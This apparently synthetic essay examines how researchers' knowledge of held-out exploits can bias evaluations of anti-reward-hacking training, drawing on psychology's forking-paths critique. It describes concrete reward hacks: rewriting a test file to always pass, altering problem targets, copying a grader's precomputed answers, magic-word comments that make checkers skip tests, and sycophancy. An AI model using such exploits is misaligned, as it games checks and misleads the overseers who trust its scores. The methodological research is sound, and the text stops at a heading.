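# How researchers' knowledge of held-out exploits can bias tests of anti-reward-hacking training

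## Reward hacking, countermeasures and what a held-out exploit is meant to show

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Language models can learn to do this during reinforcement learning, in which a program or a second model scores a model's repeated attempts at tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Changes to training that are meant to reduce reward hacking are called countermeasures. To find out whether a countermeasure does more than suppress the particular hacks in its training data, researchers keep some exploits out of training and test the model on those. They often know which exploits these are while they are still designing the method. Even if nobody runs the test early or intends to mislead, that knowledge can influence the design so that the method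 scores better on the held-out exploits than it would on exploits its designers had never heard of.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a very simple case of reward hacking. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. It works with two files: solution.py, which states the problem and leaves a blank for the expression, and test.py, which checks the answer. The model earns the reward if test.py returns True. Because it can write to both files, it can either find a correct expression or rewrite test.py to always return True. A separate check, which the model never sees, compares the expression with the original numbers and target. An attempt that passes test.py but fails this second check counts as a hack.

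Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, ended its training with a hacking rate of 96%. Before reinforcement learning, it had imitated about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained a hack. Nearly all of its own hacks rewrote test.py. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which saw no such examples, reached 61%. It changed the target in solution.py to a number it could reach and left test.py unchanged. The two models' hacks belong to different exploit families, which are groups of reward hacks that use the same flaw.

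Agents with more tools find less obvious exploits. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which should have taken about eight steps. Instead, it listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them, finishing in two steps. Across the 13 models Thaman tested, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

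### Countermeasures, and why the trained exploit is a weak test

The most direct countermeasure is to penalize hacks that a detector catches. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes setting the reward of every confirmed hack to zero. Developers can also filter hacked examples out of the training data. Khalifa and colleagues did this with the worked solutions, and hacking stayed near zero. Another approach is to change the prompts, either forbidding the hack or requesting it during training and dropping the request afterward. Developers can also train on examples of good conduct. The MiMo developers took cases in which their model had hacked, had it reconsider the faulty step and continue properly, and added the corrected versions to its training data. Developers also repair the scoring itself, but this fixes only the flaws they have found.

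Suppose a developer penalizes tampering with files in the Countdown task. A simple comparison of the files before and after catches it every time, and the penalties that Khalifa and colleagues tried brought hacking below 20%. The model may have become less inclined to exploit flaws, or it may have learned only to leave those files alone. The rate of file tampering is low in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened. The difference matters once the model is given a task with a different flaw.

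There is good evidence that a model can switch to another exploit when one is blocked. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model judged the answers and its verdict was the only reward. In four runs, the researchers used a rule to mask one of the judge's weaknesses, simulating a patch, and recorded a prediction before training of which weakness the trained model would exploit instead. They were right in three of the four. They based their predictions on how readily the judge accepted each kind of bad answer and how often the untrained model already produced it. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the wrong prediction in all four runs.

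A patch can also fail to stop the exploit it was written for. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated rule systems, for areas such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, in which each new loophole prompted a new rule. Loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds. Many of the new rules addressed the visible form of an exploit, and later outputs complied with the wording while using the same mechanism. A test for the old form would have recorded an improvement.

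Before training began, the MiMo developers had a dedicated agent try to hack their coding environments, and gave it the exploits they already knew. It found many others they had not seen and their clean-up procedures did not cover. They repaired the environments and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, and repeated this until it found nothing more. They kept auditing during training because the model might discover shortcuts that the screening had missed.

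### The held-out split

The usual answer is to test on exploit families that training never touched. A researcher lists the families, divides them in two, applies the countermeasure on tasks that expose only the first part, and then measures hacking on tasks that expose the second. The result needs a comparison with the same model trained without the countermeasure. If *r* is the rate of hacking on the held-out families, the quantity of interest is

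*r*(without the countermeasure) − *r*(with the countermeasure).

The division should run between families, not just between problems. Khalifa and colleagues kept 1,000 Countdown problems back for validation, which is normal practice, but all of them have the same two writable files, so hacking rates on those problems give no information about other flaws.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-language-model research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed called djinn whose problems can be split by exploit. It had about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. Each type had its own flawed checking program, and there was a secure checker for comparison. Some flaws were trivial to exploit, such as a checker that accepted any program containing a particular comment. Others were hard for the best open coding models of the time, such as a checker that worked out the right answers from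 data that the submitted program could alter. Each problem description also included a hint, presented as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, but its Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Reinforcement learning did produce hacking when Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack reliably and also hacked in held-out environments with a different structure. EleutherAI then turned to fine-tuning (further training on worked examples). It used 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and evaluated the models on the other 13.

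| Model after fine-tuning | Held-out exploits, prompted to hack | Held-out exploits, not prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits when the prompt asked for them, but they differed in how often they did so unasked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, so much of what spread from the first 13 types to the other 13 was probably inclination rather than skill. The table also shows why the comparison model matters. Qwen 3 32B scores under 5% on held-out exploits with no countermeasure, so a score that low after a countermeasure would not by itself show that the countermeasure worked.

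EleutherAI measured how hacking spreads, not how a countermeasure does. Testing a countermeasure on the same testbed would mean starting with a model that hacks on all 26 types, training against hacking on 13, and seeing whether the rate falls on the rest. Hacking may spread where a countermeasure does not. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports both hacking and its detection across three domains: sycophancy (agreeing with the user to win approval), padding answers for length, and gaming code tests. Hacking spread easily between domains. Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The detector transferred less well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62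 when the transfer involved code gaming. These scores can't be compared directly with the hacking rates, and a countermeasure may transfer better than a detector does. Still, they are a reason not to use djinn's result to predict how far a countermeasure would spread.

Khalifa and colleagues provide some direct, more encouraging evidence that penalizing one kind of hack can reduce a different kind, though not eliminate it. They took the model they had penalized for tampering with files and gave it ordinary programming problems, where hacking meant copying the answers to the visible tests into the program. As the penalty rose, the share of hacks among solutions that passed those tests fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

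### From held-out exploits to unknown ones

A held-out score is useful mainly for what it suggests about exploits nobody has thought of, because developers can fix a flaw they know about or write a check for it. The reasoning is that if a countermeasure reduced hacking on exploit families absent from its training, it will probably also reduce hacking on unknown families, since those were absent too. This inference depends on the held-out exploits resembling the unknown ones in the ways that affect generalization, and on the method not having been fitted to the held-out exploits.

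The first condition is hard to meet, as djinn illustrates. In later work with a revised split, EleutherAI conceded that its training and held-out exploits were "highly aligned in style, format and genre", all of them programming questions with some possible exploit. Some are even more alike: one training exploit and one held-out exploit both make the checker skip its tests by placing a magic word in a comment, though the words differ. If a family is a group of hacks that use the same flaw, that family appears in both the training and held-out sets.

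Tests that use planted exploits can also miss other cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two known opportunities to cheat, a hidden solution and readable tests, to command-line tasks. The benchmark counts an agent that cheats in any other way as not hacking, so the reported rates are a lower bound. A countermeasure would therefore appear to work even if it only moved an agent from the planted exploits to an unplanted one.

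The second condition is at issue here. The familiar way to break it is through score feedback, where a researcher runs the held-out test, adjusts the method in response to the result and runs the test again. But information about the held-out exploits can also reach the method through its designers, whose knowledge may affect what they penalize, which examples they include and when they stop. Statisticians have a related worry about forking paths, where a researcher runs only one analysis but would have run another if the data had been different.

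*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* makes the designer's knowledge explicit for one simple intervention, a warning in the agent's prompt. The mildest version assumes that the developer does not know the hack, and tells the agent only that the environment may contain a vulnerability it should avoid. Other versions give the agent clues or forbid a known vulnerability. Success with these more specific warnings would be poor evidence about flaws that nobody yet knows well enough to describe. The designer's knowledge is written out in a prompt, but it is much harder to see in a penalty or in the proportions of a training set.

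By 2026, a specialist designing such a test would have found it hard not to know the common exploits. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published 331 hackable tasks and 3,632 complete records of agents hacking them, sorted into 11 categories. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divided programming hacks into 54 categories and released 517 sample transcripts, a little under half of them free of hacks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merged eleven public datasets into one collection of 92,761 rows with a common set of labels. For djinn, EleutherAI's later write-up includes a table of the exploit types on both sides of the split and how each works, including the exact string that makes one of the held-out checkers accept a wrong answer.

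This openness lets maintainers fix the tasks and other groups check the results. Knowing a category of exploit is also much less than knowing a particular exploit. Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits in their collection are specific to each task, which makes them harder to patch. But the catalogues overlap heavily. Supplying the expected output without computing it appears in *Terminal Wrench* as output spoofing, in the taxonomy of Deshpande and colleagues as value hardcoding, in *RH-Detect* as hardcoded lookup, in Thaman's benchmark as special-casing, and in djinn as hardcoding or memorization. If a team holds this family out of training, the model doesn't train on it, but the people choosing the penalties and training examples could still describe it from memory.

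## How one planned analysis can mislead: the forking-paths critique in psychology

The worry about forking paths grew out of a dispute in psychology over a more obvious fault, trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Psychologists usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A researcher who runs a single test, chosen in advance, for an effect that doesn't exist should therefore get a false positive about 5% of the time.

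Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, argued that the true false-positive rate was much higher than the nominal 5%, because researchers make many decisions after the data start to come in. They called these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found that some researchers discarded reaction times under 100 milliseconds as too fast, others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300, and others dropped the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can honestly defend whichever one gives the better result.

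To see how much this matters, they simulated experiments with no real effect. The basic design had two groups of 20 participants, with all scores drawn from the same distribution. For each kind of flexibility, they generated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
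| Whether to add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender, or test if the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and added participants | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, added participants and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who used all four would find a non-existent effect more often than not. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate would still be 21.5%. Deciding when to stop collecting data can by itself produce many false positives if the researcher checks the results often enough. Starting with 10 participants per group and testing after each additional one, up to 50, produced a false positive 22% of the time.

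They also ran a real experiment on a claim that had to be false. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The report was accurate but omitted that the study had included 34 students and a third song. The researchers had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no fixed stopping point, and had asked ten other questions, including the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank and p rose to 0.33.

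Simmons and colleagues attributed such results to the ambiguity of the decisions and the researcher's wish for a significant result, not to malice. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance. People had considered this a minor wrong, like jaywalking, but the simulations suggested it was more like robbing a bank.

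The simulations and the song experiment both involved several tests, so a researcher who has run only one might reasonably think the criticism doesn't apply to them.

### One test that could have been another

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for a researcher who runs only one planned analysis. They distinguished four testing procedures. In the notation used here, *y* is the data, *T* is the test statistic, and φ is the set of choices that determine the test, such as whom to exclude, how to code the answers, and which groups to compare.

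- *T*(*y*): there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- *T*(*y*; φ): there are many possible tests, and the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data, for example by preregistration (a public, dated record of the plan).
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the researcher runs one test, but φ depends on the data, so different data would have led to a different test.
- *T*(*y*; φ<sub>*j*</sub>) for *j* = 1, …, *J*: the researcher runs *J* tests and reports the best. This is fishing.

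Gelman and Loken thought that much of psychology followed the procedure *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the analysis choices φ depend on the data *y*. Researchers took this as an accusation of fishing and replied that they had done only one analysis. Doing only one analysis rules out fishing, but a researcher can do so and still have let the data determine φ. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a later exchange with a student, Gelman called the problem "multiple potential testing" and said that choices made while preparing the data matter just as much as the choice of comparison.

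Tests that a researcher never ran can affect how to interpret the one they did run, because a p-value depends on data nobody collected. If p = 0.03, then in a long series of repetitions with no real effect, 3% would give a statistic at least this extreme. This calculation assumes that the researcher computes the same statistic every time. If other data would have led to a different test, the 3% describes a procedure that the researcher was not following. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (*American Scientist*, 2014), the published version of Gelman and Loken's paper, states that anyone who reads a p-value as evidence has to claim that the analysis would have been the same had the data been different.

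Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher could test it among men or among women. Always testing the men gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the researcher instead looks at both groups and tests only the one where the difference is clearer, the test will be significant whenever either group's would have been, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Testing both groups and reporting the better result would give the same error rate.

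Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, extends the arithmetic to three decisions: whether to drop a questionnaire item, transform the scores, or include a control variable. These give eight possible tests, and Rubin puts the error rate at 33.66%, which is 1 − 0.95⁸. That is too high as a general estimate because it assumes that the eight tests are independent and that the researcher ends up running a significant one whenever there is one. If a coin toss decided each step, the single test at the end would still have an error rate of 5%. The error rate rises when the choice of test is linked to its result, which can easily happen if the researcher looks at the data before choosing.

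### Red and pink shirts

Gelman and Loken's most detailed example is a 2013 paper by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy. It reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to wear a red or pink shirt. The theory was that red and similar shades are associated with sexual interest and attractiveness. The evidence came from 100 online volunteers and 24 college students.

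The first choice was whom to include. Beall and Tracy's criteria called for women more than five days from the start of menstruation, but 9 of the 24 students and 22% of the internet sample did not meet this condition and were still included. The internet sample was supposed to contain only women under 40, but it included women as old as 47. Across both samples, Beall and Tracy excluded 31% of the women because their answers about their cycles were not precise or confident enough.

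Beall and Tracy combined red and pink shirts, but a difference in either colour alone would also have suited the theory. Gelman and Loken suggest that even white and grey could have been made to fit, since a bland shirt draws attention to the pink in a pale face.

Beall and Tracy could have defended other choices of days. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. The US government's women's health website gave days 10 to 17. A study of fertility and voting by Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If Beall and Tracy's data had shown many women wearing red in the first days of the cycle, they could have used that comparison instead and truthfully said they were following the literature.

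Finally, they found the pattern in both of their samples, but a pattern in only one would also have made sense. Perhaps students dress to attract attention when they are fertile, while older women, many of them married, don't. Or perhaps students dress to avoid attention then because they don't want to get pregnant. Durante and her co-authors reported this kind of split, with fertility having opposite effects on the politics of single and married women.

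Three options for the colours, two for the comparison days and three for the samples make 18 possible analyses, before any decision about exclusions. Many of these analyses overlap, so the number does not translate into an error rate. But it shows that researchers can firmly predict in advance that fertile women wear more red and still leave most of the analysis open.

Gelman and Loken do not accuse anyone of cheating. They believe Beall and Tracy's statement that they were not fishing, and they regret having used the term "fishing" themselves, because it suggests someone consciously trying one comparison after another. Given the data, each step would have seemed to the researchers like the only sensible one. Years later, Gelman made a similar complaint about press coverage of Brian Wansink, a food researcher who resigned from Cornell University after an investigation found academic misconduct.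 He argued that stories about cheats make honest mistakes look dishonest and lead honest researchers to believe that their own methods must be fine.

The example shows that other defensible analyses were available, but nobody can observe what Beall and Tracy would have done with different data. Nosek, Spies and Motyl provide better evidence that honest researchers can be misled. They found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a new sample and a fixed analysis. The repetition would have had a 99% chance of reaching significance if their first estimate had been right, but it gave p = 0.59.

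### Two replies

Tracy and Beall replied in July 2013, after Gelman criticized their paper in the magazine *Slate*. Gelman (2013) reproduced their reply in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my criticism of their paper*. Tracy and Beall shared several of his broader concerns about social psychology but said that much of what he had said about their study was incorrect. They said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which followed from earlier research, including a published paper of their own. They also said that using days 6 to 14 was standard practice in their field.

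They replied again when they saw Gelman and Loken's paper, and Gelman quoted this response at length. They feared that readers would take speculation about their methods as a factual charge against their integrity. After an attempt to repeat the study found no effect, they suspected that the weather made a difference. Their earlier data gave this idea some support, and a new study with 209 participants produced the interaction they had predicted. When they pooled all four of their samples (779 people), the original effect was weaker but still there. In one version, with days 7 to 14 as the fertile window, the odds ratio was 1.76 (p = 0.046), compared with 3.85 and 8.67 in the original paper.

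This is a good answer to the charge that Tracy and Beall invented the hypothesis afterward, and their statement that the two papers contained all their data on the question addresses the suspicion of unpublished failures. But Gelman and Loken had made neither charge. An earlier paper can show that the hypothesis came before the data, but not that the choices of colours, exclusions and comparison days did. Gelman also pointed out that in their later research Tracy and Beall got different data and analysed them differently, as one would expect from the critique. They did test the weather hypothesis on new participants, as they should have. The pooled analysis is weaker support, since it includes the two samples in which they first found the effect.

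Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, raises a more basic objection by questioning whether untaken paths should count at all. He considers a researcher who includes a control variable because it correlates with the outcome in that sample. Gelman and Loken would imagine repetitions of the study in which the variable is sometimes included and sometimes left out. Rubin replies that the researcher can just as well refer the p-value to repetitions in which it is always included. The inference is then conditional on the path actually taken, so there is only one test, and its error rate is 5%.

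Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, applies this to the song experiment. On this view, p = 0.040 is correct for an imagined series of experiments that always adjust for father's age. The higher error rates that Simmons and colleagues calculated apply to a different claim, that at least one of several analyses would show an effect, and researchers seldom make that claim. Rubin compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows an 8. The successful throw had a 5% chance of showing an 8, even though the chance of at least one 8 in 20 throws is 64%.

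Rubin is right that an error rate has no meaning until someone specifies the series of repetitions it refers to. But the conditional rate doesn't help a reader of the song experiment judge its result. Suppose, similarly, that a friend will roll a 20-sided die up to 20 times and tell you only about an 8. Even if the die is fair, there is a 64% chance that you will hear about an 8, so hearing about one gives you little reason to think the die is loaded. Knowing that the particular roll had a 5% chance of landing on 8 doesn't change that.

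Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead, but he classes the resulting error as theoretical rather than statistical. To address it, he proposes open data, checks of how the result changes under other reasonable analyses, and closer scrutiny of the theory. Gelman would rather see all the relevant comparisons reported together than a single preregistered one. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the 5% means than about whether to believe that a song makes people younger.

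Giving up p-values does not remove the problem either. Gelman and Loken anticipate a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different paper, but insists that a paper should report what was found. They have some sympathy for this view, but say the finding must then be weighed against what was plausible beforehand, as in Bayesian statistics. In Daryl Bem's experiment on extrasensory perception, for example, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. If every true success rate were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the students' true rate exceeded chance would be over 99%, but that assumption is very generous to extrasensory perception. Gelman and Loken add that a proper Bayesian analysis should use all the data, including the comparisons the researcher chose not to highlight.

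### From observed data to known exploits

The critique also applies to training research, with the held-out exploits in place of the data. Let *H* be the held-out exploit families, *m* the training method, and *S*(*m*; *H*) the hacking rate on *H* after training with *m*. Someone who uses this rate to predict behaviour on unknown exploits assumes that the method's designers chose *m* independently of *H*. If they knew *H* and it influenced their choice, the score is *S*(*m*(*H*); *H*), which has the same form as *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). This can happen even if they built only one method and tested it only once.

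Gelman and Loken's question here is whether the team would have built the same method if other exploit families had been held out. EleutherAI's djinn testbed has 13 exploit types on each side of the split, so it is easy to imagine the two halves swapped. If the designers would then have penalized different behaviour or written different training examples, their method depends on the split.

Designers may not feel that they are tuning anything. Penalizing hardcoded answers because everyone knows models hardcode answers is a sensible choice, as was Beall and Tracy's use of their field's usual fertility window. "We didn't run the held-out test until the end" resembles "we did only one analysis". It rules out feedback from test scores, but it does not show that the design was independent of the test. Showing that would take evidence that the designers finished the whole method before they learned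 what *H* contained. A dated description of the general idea would not be enough, just as Tracy and Beall's earlier paper did not settle which colours to count.

Knowledge of *H* biases the comparison only if it leads to choices that help more on *H* than on exploits nobody knows about. In the counterpart to the coin-toss case, a team could know every held-out exploit and still choose its learning rate for reasons unrelated to them.

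The analogy is weaker in one important respect. Psychologists make analysis choices in response to data they have seen, including its noise, so a typical false positive is a chance pattern that tends to disappear in a larger sample. Training researchers may have seen no held-out results, but they are influenced by knowing which test is coming. The resulting drop in hacking on *H* can be real and can reappear every time someone repeats the training and the test. Running more attempts per problem would make the estimate more precise but no more informative about unknown exploits.

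Often there is also no p-value, only a difference between two hacking rates, so there is no 5% error rate to inflate and no significance threshold to correct. This changes the force of Rubin's objection. Conditional on *H*, the score correctly shows that the method reduced hacking on those exploits, and a developer worried about them can use the result as it stands. But the claim that the method generalizes is about exploits outside *H*, and a result conditional on *H* does not address that claim.

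Another of Gelman's criticisms fits this situation better. Tracy and Beall had said that the choice of fertility window didn't particularly matter, as long as researchers made it beforehand. Gelman answered that even a preregistered and replicated result would then be a finding about days 6 to 14, which might not be the days of peak fertility. Similarly, a low hacking rate on 13 exploits that the designers knew is a finding about those 13, unless there is reason to think the designers would have built the same method if they had known a different 13.

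## How knowledge of a test reaches a model when nobody runs the test

Suppose a team is building a countermeasure, and one of the held-out exploits is the shortcut o3 took in Thaman's benchmark: copying from a file of precomputed answers in the task folder. None of the training tasks contains such a file, though many contain other files that the model doesn't need. When the team discusses which behaviours to penalize, someone suggests penalizing the model for opening files that the task never mentioned, and everyone agrees. Someone else suggests penalizing attempts to contact outside servers. Nobody objects, but none of the held-out exploits involves a server, so the team never makes this a priority. The team trains the model on the training tasks, and the penalty makes it less likely to open files that a task doesn't mention. The team then runs the held-out test, which it does only once,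 and the model leaves the answer file alone.

The researchers' knowledge affected which penalties they thought of and which they pursued. The penalties shaped the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour, and the weights produced the score. With *H* for the held-out exploits, *m* for the method and *S* for the score, the route is

*H* → the ideas the designers consider and pursue → *m* → the weights → *S*(*m*; *H*).

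Knowledge of the test leaked through the researcher. No held-out task entered the training data and no held-out score came back to the team, so a search of the data would find nothing and the log of test runs would have a single entry. Training runs are expensive, so a team can try only a few of its ideas. The discarded idea, a penalty on contacting servers, matters as much as the adopted one because it might have stopped an exploit that nobody had yet seen.

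Machine-learning researchers have long known about the general problem. *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them* (Langford, 2015), a repost of a 2005 blog entry, calls it "human-loop overfitting." A person acts as part of the learning algorithm, and nobody accounts for what that person has seen. For example, someone looks at how the training and test examples cluster together and then picks an algorithm.

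Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described the same problem in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, for agents tested on a single standard environment such as Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. A designer who knows the best way to drive the car could write it into the agent and beat every agent that actually learns. Nobody would accept that as a result, but designers can use the same knowledge in smaller ways when they choose a learning rate or how to represent the car's position to the agent. Whiteson and colleagues thought that this bias was usually unintentional and that even well-meaning researchers were prone to it. However, their designers could practise on the test environment without limit, so they knew more than a team that has only read a description of the held-out exploits.

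### Contamination, score feedback and recognition

Three other failures can make a held-out score too high. One is contamination, where test items get into the training data. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet*, cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition benchmark, had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Researchers can find and delete such copies, but they can't remove the influence of their own knowledge of a test from a finished method.

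Score feedback requires running the test but not knowing what it contains. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this feedback as a slow leak. By 2024, about 10,000 scores had accumulated on the same 100 private puzzles from ARC, a series of abstract reasoning benchmarks. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) points out that researchers normally improve a method after seeing its results, which makes it hard to tell when improvement turns into overfitting.

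Still, Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse caused little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks, most of them for classification. This is reassuring about score feedback, but less so about leakage through the researcher. Most of those benchmarks have thousands of test items of the same kinds as the training data, so a designer learns little of use from a description of the test. A held-out exploit test may have only a few exploit families, deliberately different from the ones in training, so a designer who knows their names knows a lot about the test.

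A model may also recognize a test. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes agents playing public games from the latest ARC benchmark with the games' names removed. A model could still recognize a game from how it looks or responds, and use what it had learned about that game in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark, used the benchmark's mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor ARC. This is some evidence of such familiarity. In a test for reward hacking, a model that recognized the test might behave well only there. Leakage through the researcher can happen even when the model doesn't recognize the test.

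An experiment with AI agents as the designers comes close to separating knowledge of a test from score feedback. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three systems in which coding agents repeatedly write a program, receive a score and try to raise the score. The task was to write a signal-filtering algorithm. The agents received scores in both conditions, but they could read the evaluator's code, including its fixed test cases, in only one.

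| Test of the finished programs | Average gain from reading the evaluator |
|---|---|
| The original test cases | 0.093 |
| New cases of the same kinds | 0.052 |
| New kinds of signal and noise | 0.009 |

The protected programs averaged about 0.70 on all three tests, so a gain of 0.093 is substantial, but almost none of it carried over to new kinds of cases. The experiment covered one task, with three runs per setting. The agents could also use the test cases directly in the programs they wrote, whereas a researcher's knowledge can affect a model only through training. The evaluator's code also revealed the scoring rule, which may account for some of the gain.

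### Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) give the best-known classification of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

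| Type | What goes wrong | Does it cover a designer who knows the held-out exploits? |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test on the training data | No |
| Joint pre-processing | They prepare training and test data together | No |
| Joint feature selection | They choose the model's inputs partly by performance on the test data | Similar, but it requires test results |
| Duplicates | The same items are in both sets | No |
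| Illegitimate features | The model uses information it shouldn't have, such as a proxy for the answer | No |
| Temporal leakage | Some test data are older than the training data | No |
| Non-independence | Training and test data come from the same people or units | No, though related exploits on both sides of a split would count |
| Sampling bias | The test data don't represent the cases the claim is about | Similar in effect |

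None of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage covers leakage through the researcher. The first four types come under the heading of a lack of clean separation between training and test data, and Kapoor and Narayanan require that separation at every step, including modelling. Choosing a penalty is a modelling step, so leakage through the researcher arguably belongs under that heading. But all four types involve some computation on the test data, which leakage through the researcher does not.

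Sampling bias has the most similar result, because in both cases the tested exploits don't represent the unknown ones. But the cause is different, since a team could draw a fair sample of held-out families at random and then make it unrepresentative by designing the training around it.

Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately limited their work to studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They explicitly excluded research on machine-learning methods, which includes research on countermeasures. Their remedies don't transfer well to that research. They propose a 21-question form on which researchers argue, among other things, that the test set never interacts with the training data. The team that penalized opening stray files could truthfully argue this even if knowledge of the test influenced its choice of penalty.

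Kapoor and Narayanan could also measure the effect of the errors they found by correcting them and repeating the analyses. Four papers on predicting civil wars had reported that complex models far outperformed an older statistical method. After the corrections, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth. When knowledge of the test has influenced a method's design, there is no faulty step to correct, so measuring the effect would require someone to design the method again without that knowledge.

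### Would the choice have been the same?

A team can apply Gelman and Loken's question to each design choice separately by asking whether it would have made the same choice if other exploits had been held out. The team clearly would not have added the penalty on opening stray files if the held-out exploits had involved checkers that accept any program containing a magic word, because nobody would have been thinking about answer files. The number of attempts the model makes between updates is harmless if the team set it by how much its hardware could hold, since it would have chosen the same number whatever was in the test.

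A penalty on hardcoded answers is harder to judge. If hardcoding is among the held-out exploits, the team knew the test would include it, but published catalogues of exploits also list it, and many teams would penalize it anyway. The researchers may sincerely say that they would have penalized it without knowing what was in the test. They can't check this, and even if they are right, they might have made the penalty weaker or written fewer examples to go with it. Design notes from before the team chose the split would be better evidence, as would an earlier project in which the team used the same penalty.

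*ARES-LSHADE* (Naeem, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes similar choices in a competition to find the lowest points of 24 mathematical functions. The rules let an algorithm evaluate each function but not use the parameters that define it. An early version started its final search from positions stored in the problem files, which were usually at or very near the answers, and it solved all 24 functions in small tests. Those positions were specific to these functions, and the team removed the feature before submitting. The replacement started from the best point the algorithm had found in its own search, from points around it and from random points. This procedure would be the same for any set of functions.

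Naeem and colleagues kept one doubtful feature of their algorithm, which still read some facts about each function's shape from the files, such as whether the function was rotated. The previous year's winner had done this too, so they might well have done it anyway, but they warned reviewers that a stricter reading of the rules could exclude it. They had an advantage over a team building a countermeasure, because their algorithm's use of the files was visible in its code.

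A team's choice can depend on the held-out exploits without favouring them. For example, a team might read about one of these exploits and notice that its own logs cut off long attempts. Fixing the logs could help the team catch every kind of hack equally.

The method can also influence the choice of test. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* notes that researchers may plan a study around conditions in which they expect their method to do well. A team with a finished method could hold out the exploits it expects the method to handle. The score would then be too high even though the test had no influence on the method.

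### Twenty exploits and five fixes

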